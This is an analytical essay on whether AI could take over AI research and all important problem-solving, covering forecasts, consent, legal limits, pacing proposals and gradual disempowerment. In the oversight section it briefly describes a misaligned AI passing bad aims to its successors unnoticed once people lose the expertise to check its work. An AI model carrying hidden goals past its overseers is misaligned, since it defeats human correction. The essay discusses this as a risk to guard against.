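In AIDE², by the company Weco, one AI agent rewrote another. The rewrite changed only the program around the model, so it is not evidence that AI can train a better successor.

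### Speeding up without inventing

AI can make a company's research much faster even if people come up with all the good ideas. Suppose one idea in 20 works, and a researcher needs ten working days to test each one. The researcher then finds a useful method about every 200 working days. If AI agents write the code and run the experiments, and each test then takes two days, the researcher finds one about every 40 days. Progress is five times as fast, as long as the company has enough compute for five times as many experiments.

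The same agents might achieve nothing alone. Of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed that take people four to eight hours, more than half required help. An agent that needs help with half of such tasks would finish a project of ten without help only about once in 1,000 attempts. If a researcher spends a few minutes correcting the agent at each difficult point, all ten tasks can succeed. The agent working alone would fail on InnovationEval, but a measure of the company's progress would show a large gain from the agent working with the researcher.

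Much of AI's progress also comes from small improvements. Thirty-five gains of 2 per cent double a model's efficiency, even if none is worth publishing. Anthropic argues that discoveries as important as the transformer are years apart. Most progress between them, it argues, comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI is good at this kind of work.

Even so, Anthropic says that checking code has become a bottleneck, because its staff can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. It also says its employees now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Choosing between ideas therefore seems to limit work there more than coming up with them does. In Anthropic's own test of deciding what to do next, Claude usually did worse than a researcher who was on the right track.

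### Forecasts of full automation

Simple extrapolation suggests that AI could soon take over the AI research that people still do. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projects from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues say tentative extrapolations suggest that months-long AI research projects will be automated in mid-2028.

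Such projections depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The share of Anthropic's work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. If it continued in a straight line, it would reach 51 per cent in January 2027 and 100 per cent around November 2027. If it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it would reach 92 per cent in January but never quite reach 100. The difference matters for full automation because the last few per cent may include the decisions that people find hardest to hand over. Even 100 per cent would not be full automation, since someone would still be supervising the work.

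The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave only a 50 per cent chance of it happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

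A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The panel forecast when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

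Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. AI research is one occupation, done almost entirely on computers, with many results that are quick to check. The panel's milestone requires AI to succeed in every such occupation, so it won't be reached until AI succeeds in the hardest one. The panel also answered in April and May, before Anthropic's figures on supervision and METR's assessment were published. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research.

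But the different questions can't explain all of the disagreement, since the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass experts at virtually everything soon after it can replace AI researchers. That would require automated research to keep accelerating, which depends on how much progress additional research effort yields and how much compute is available for experiments. The resulting models would also have to become good at work such as law or management, where results come slowly or are disputed. Someone who doubts either step could accept METR's estimate and still expect the panel's milestone to be decades away.

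The AI Futures Project's forecast is more up to date, but it relies heavily on one acceleration, which METR could only estimate at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the figure is 1.3, Anthropic's past year would look like a good year for an AI company and a 2027 forecast would be much harder to justify, whereas the panel's dates would look far too late if it is 3.

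## Decisions that people keep for themselves

Even if AI becomes able to replace the best human researchers, people may still have work to do. The fourth premise of the argument for full automation is that no important problem requires a human contribution and that people will not reserve any of the work for themselves. The first part depends on what counts as a solution and the second on what people want, so better AI alone can't settle either one.

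### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber contrasted "tame" problems with "wicked" ones. Finding a checkmate in five moves is tame, because the goal is clear and anyone can see whether a player has reached it. Poverty is a wicked problem, because the solution depends largely on which definition of poverty people choose. If poverty means low income, the solution may be to give people cash, but if it means a lack of skills or a weak local economy, the solution is different.

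Rittel and Webber listed ten features of wicked problems. One is that work on them has no natural end, and planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Another is that planners can't practise, because a city that builds a motorway as an experiment has to live with the results.

Most of these features make a problem hard for computers and people alike. The one that might keep people at work is that solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and people disagree about which are better. Suppose a sea wall would prevent £1 trillion of flood damage in 100 years' time. If people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, the wall is worth about £370 billion today, but at 4 per cent it is worth only about £20 billion. The right rate depends partly on future economic growth, which a computer might forecast better than people can, but also on how much people alive now should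 give up for people who haven't been born.

Some philosophers think such questions have correct answers, in which case AI might find them. But for some problems, people's agreement is part of the solution. A fair peace plan, for example, doesn't end a war if both armies reject it.

### Consent without the work

In Colombia, the government and the FARC, the country's largest rebel group, negotiated for four years to end a war that had lasted half a century. The negotiators did nearly all the work on the agreement, but voters, who each spent a few minutes voting, rejected it in October 2016 by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent. The negotiators revised it, and Congress approved the new version the following month.

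AI can already do some of the drafting. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that helps groups find common ground. Members of the public in Britain wrote their opinions on a disputed question. The system drafted several joint statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one that was likely to have wide support. The members criticised the statement, and the system revised it. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. However, the participants had not been at war with each other, and endorsing a statement did not require them to give anything up.

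AI can also persuade people. In another 2024 experiment, by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

AI might therefore do the drafting, bargaining and persuading, and people would only have to consent. But their consent means less as AI gets better at persuading them. If a system could win 90 per cent support for either of two opposite treaties, a vote for one of them would show hardly anything about what people wanted.

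### A system that asks one question

A system that could solve every important problem might first ask each adult one question about what they want. If the world's six billion or so adults took a minute each, they would spend 100 million hours answering, or about 1/70,000 of the hours people now work in a year. The human share of the effort would then be tiny but not zero, if answering counts as effort, which depends on how the system uses the answer.

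| What the answer does | Example | Could the system manage without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a wish | A man says he would rather keep his sight than his hearing | Yes, if it can predict his answer |
| Forms a wish | A woman works out how much she would give up for people in 2150 | Only if she accepts a conclusion she did not reach herself |
| Gives permission | A voter accepts a treaty | No, even if it can predict the vote |

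Stating a wish is not effort in the sense used here, because wanting a solution is not part of the work of finding one. The man's answer is information, like a patient's blood sample.

A computer may need people's permission even when it can predict their decision. If a system could predict every vote correctly, an election would give it no new information, but few people would let it cancel the election. Giving permission takes almost no work, however, so a problem that needs only permission from people is a poor counterexample to the claim that computers could do all the work.

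A woman who is working out what she wants compares aims and decides between them, as a health ministry does when it chooses between malaria and tuberculosis. A computer could set out the consequences of each choice and the arguments for it. If it also made the choice, she would do none of the work, but the aim might not be hers. Some people would happily let the computer decide. Others would want to make up their own minds, and they would be doing part of the work of choosing which problem to solve.

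Asking people only once what they want would probably not be enough either, because people change their minds when they see results, and new generations want different things. If the system had asked only in 1800, it would still be following the wishes of people who mostly thought women should not vote.

### Susskind's limits

Susskind argues that people might keep some tasks even if machines did everything better. One reason is comparative advantage. People may also prefer a human to do a task, which he calls a preference limit, or believe that a human ought to do it, which he calls a moral limit.

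People may prefer work done by humans because they like things made by hand, admire human achievement, or want empathy. Susskind distinguishes understanding someone's feelings from sharing them, and machines are getting good only at understanding them.

These preferences would keep some people employed, but few of them concern solving important problems. For example, a patient who wants a human nurse doesn't usually care whether a human discovered her medicine.

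People are also less likely to keep a preference for human work when it gives them much worse results. If a human doctor missed five cancers in 100 and an AI missed four, many patients might stay with the doctor, but far fewer would if the AI missed only one in 1,000. Susskind raises this objection to his own argument, and adds that people may even come to prefer work by machines.

Moral limits matter more here because they apply to decisions about war, punishment and medical treatment. Some philosophers think only people can make real moral judgements, others think only people can bear responsibility, and still others think a defendant is owed judgement by a fellow human. Susskind also includes the task of giving AI its values, which most researchers assume people should do.

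The argument from responsibility is the weakest of these. A court can fine a company for what its system does, and imprison directors who were reckless, without requiring a person to do the system's work. A person can also be involved without affecting the decisions. An official who decides 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each and may simply approve whatever the computer recommends.

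Susskind thinks a moral limit on what machines do can survive any improvement in them only if it ignores results completely. Suppose human judges convict 30 of every 1,000 innocent defendants, and an AI convicts one. Keeping human judges would then mean 29 more wrongful convictions. Someone could still insist on human judges, but many people who now say that only a person should pass judgement would probably change their minds.

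### Rules that reserve work for people

People have turned some of these beliefs into legal barriers. American and British courts have ruled that only a person can be named as the inventor on a patent. A drug company therefore has a reason to keep a person involved in inventing its drugs, or at least to claim that a person invented them.

Other rules loosen as people gain confidence in the machines. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Becker's Hospital Review*, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and doctors become less involved in stages. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that each review takes three minutes and that the weekly sample covers 2 per cent of patients. Neither figure comes from Utah's rules.

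| Stage | What the doctor does | Doctor's time per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the AI issues it | 50 hours |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards | 50 hours |
| Later patients | Checks a weekly sample | 1 hour |

Moving to the second stage doesn't save the doctor any time, but patients no longer have to wait for approval, so the doctor stops being a bottleneck before the human share of the work falls.

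The worse a mistake would be, the more evidence is needed to loosen a rule safely. If none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. That rate might be acceptable for acne cream but not for heart drugs. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, though renewing a prescription a doctor chose is easier than choosing one.

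European law has restricted important decisions made solely by computer since 2018. Britain relaxed its version in 2025, so companies can automate most such decisions if they let people ask for a human review. Humans then have to review only the cases where someone asks. Illinois tightened its rules the same year, banning AI from providing therapy but letting licensed therapists use it for administrative help.

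Any of these rules could change, but they show that people sometimes keep work from machines for reasons other than what the machines can do.

### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, and people to stay in control as they do. They call AI a "normal technology", by which they mean an important technology that spreads as electricity did. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged their factories around electric power and changed how they hired and trained workers. He expects a similar reorganisation around AI to take decades.

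He compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine but does none of the lifting. In software, he says, writing and correcting code was perhaps a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, making that third instant would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast. People still decide what to build, and they have to understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it.

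Narayanan also found that over about two years AI agents had become much more accurate but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. Reliability here includes giving the same result each time and failing in ways that people can repair, so a hospital has good reason to wait until agents are more reliable.

This is a strong argument against sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker one against full automation. Narayanan himself thinks AI will transform the economy over a couple of decades, even if models stop improving. AI could also do much of the work of reorganising a company, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. New companies can avoid reorganisation by starting with AI.

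Narayanan and Kapoor say their view holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Narayanan doubts that even this would quickly put everyone out of work, since clinical trials would still take years. But slow trials are only a reason to expect delay. The exception also matters more now than when they first stated it, because there are signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

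His claim that people will stay in control is partly a forecast and partly a political aim. He says a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI had good values, and that preventing it will take policy and politics. He also argues that the purpose of science is human understanding. If so, a question in basic science isn't fully answered until people understand the answer, which they have to learn for themselves. This argument doesn't extend to practical problems like malaria, where a cure works whether or not anyone understands it.

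### Burnham's call for permanent control

Some politicians want to make human control a permanent rule. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under its principles, AI would do what people want, and people could step in when it goes wrong. Developers would also disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check developers' work, and the public could be confident that AI is a force for good.

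Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of him reading from it. The institute wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, but that it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go.

A person can control a system without doing any of the work, for example by being able to switch it off but never needing to, so Burnham's principle is compatible with full automation. The principle would keep people working only if staying in control required them to follow what the system was doing, which gets harder as the system gets faster and more capable. They could use other AI to monitor the system, but then they would have to trust that AI.

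A declaration also needs support from the countries that build AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham proposed global standards at the same meeting. The White House worries that limits would make American companies lose their lead over Chinese ones. Burnham replies that Britain can act as an honest broker because it is an American ally that also works with China. British mediation may help to start negotiations, but it doesn't give either country a reason to accept a limit it doesn't want.

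### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader control of the pace. The speed limit would make a company that had trained a much stronger model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

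Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company is also delaying training its next model.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a wait could work. The developer gives an auditor a short code that identifies the exact version of the model, and can use that version only for safety tests until the wait is over. A company might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, so the proposal compares each version with the last model that completed a wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early.

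The main objection to a waiting period is that it would achieve little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested its effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

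The delay is short because research continues with the previous model. Suppose that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 60-day wait, the old model does the work the new one would do in 40 days, so the company loses only 20 days. Over six generations, it would lose 120 days.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use the law to protect leading companies from competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

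Any delay also has a downside. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI will eventually halve that number, a 126-day delay in getting there would mean about 1.7 million more deaths. But if the delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.02 percentage points, it would save about as many lives on average. People who disagree about the delay mostly disagree about whether it would reduce the danger by that much.

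Amodei rejects a complete pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would mean giving up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. His speed limit would give people time to test models but would not reserve any of the research for them.

### When rivals stop using people

Rules and preferences that keep people at work may not last if competitors abandon them. Suppose two companies make the same product, and one still employs people to do work that AI could do. Its costs are £110 per unit, while its rival's are £100. If the rival charges £105, the first company must lose either money or customers. A law that requires both companies to employ people for this work removes the pressure, as long as customers can't buy from a country without the law.

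Countries can put similar pressure on each other. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 10 per cent because it automates everything. After 20 years, the second economy will be 3.7 times as large as the first, and the slower country may fear for its security. The pressure is even stronger in combat, because a ship that waits for a person to approve each shot may not have time to stop a missile.

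Slowing AI development by agreement would be difficult, but not impossible. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that several companies in several countries would have to agree. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports one critic's view that a slowdown is impossible because rivals would not join. But in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was easier to agree on because neither side gains much by letting AI make that decision, whereas both might gain a great deal from faster AI research.

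People can also keep their own ways without matching their rivals. The Amish limit their use of modern machinery, and their population in North America doubles about every 20 years. But a state with a modern army protects them, and they don't compete to cure diseases. A laboratory that employed only human researchers could survive on donations, but if an automated laboratory cured malaria first, the human one would contribute little or nothing to the cure. People's share in solving a problem can therefore fall to zero even if some of them never stop working on it.

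### Losing the skill to oversee

People who do none of the work may become unable to check it. Chan and colleagues argue that as people leave AI research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. An AI system with bad aims might then pass them on to its successors without anyone realising.

A study of Polish doctors suggests that a skill can fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that can become cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI fell to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

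Narayanan calls a related problem the dependence spiral. Someone who uses AI for a task they haven't mastered loses what little skill they had, and then needs AI even more. Narayanan tries to learn a task before he hands it to AI.

Regular practice could preserve some skills. Pilots train in simulators for emergencies they may never meet, and doctors could do some examinations without AI. But practice can only preserve skills people already have. If AI research moves on to methods no person has used, people would have to keep learning those methods just to oversee the research, and employers would have little commercial reason to pay for the training.

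### Losing the power of being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over these roles, governments and companies lose one of their main reasons to serve people.

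The loss that others would suffer if people stopped working is one measure of both the human share of effort and people's bargaining power. A general strike is a serious threat when people do most of the work, but it would hardly matter in Restrepo's model, where almost nothing would be lost if people stopped.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live mainly on oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and often listen to them less. Full automation could reduce a government's dependence on its people even further. Even an oil-rich dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated police and weapons could replace them.

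In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little influence. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them. The process could be hard to stop because companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Norway is a partial counterexample. It became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Pensioners also have political influence in many countries, although most no longer work. These examples show that rights can outlast economic usefulness. But they don't show what would happen if a government needed nobody, because Norway still needs its citizens' labour, and pensioners rely on younger people to run the state and obey its laws.

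Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but hardly consider that people might notice, organise and reverse these losses. Jedlička expects major conflict over AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist, because people act on what they expect to happen. This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic and political pressure to weaken it.

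If people lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work, resistance is more likely to succeed early than late. But the early stages may bring cheaper goods and better medicine, which would give people less reason to resist. Chan and colleagues add that automating the work of government could reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize power. They also see some reasons for hope, since wide access to AI could help other groups keep such a person in check.

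People have a reason to reserve some work for themselves even when machines would do it better. A country could require human soldiers, judges and senior officials so that a government giving illegal orders would still need people to carry them out. This would be somewhat less efficient, and it would work only if the government had no machines ready to replace people who refused.
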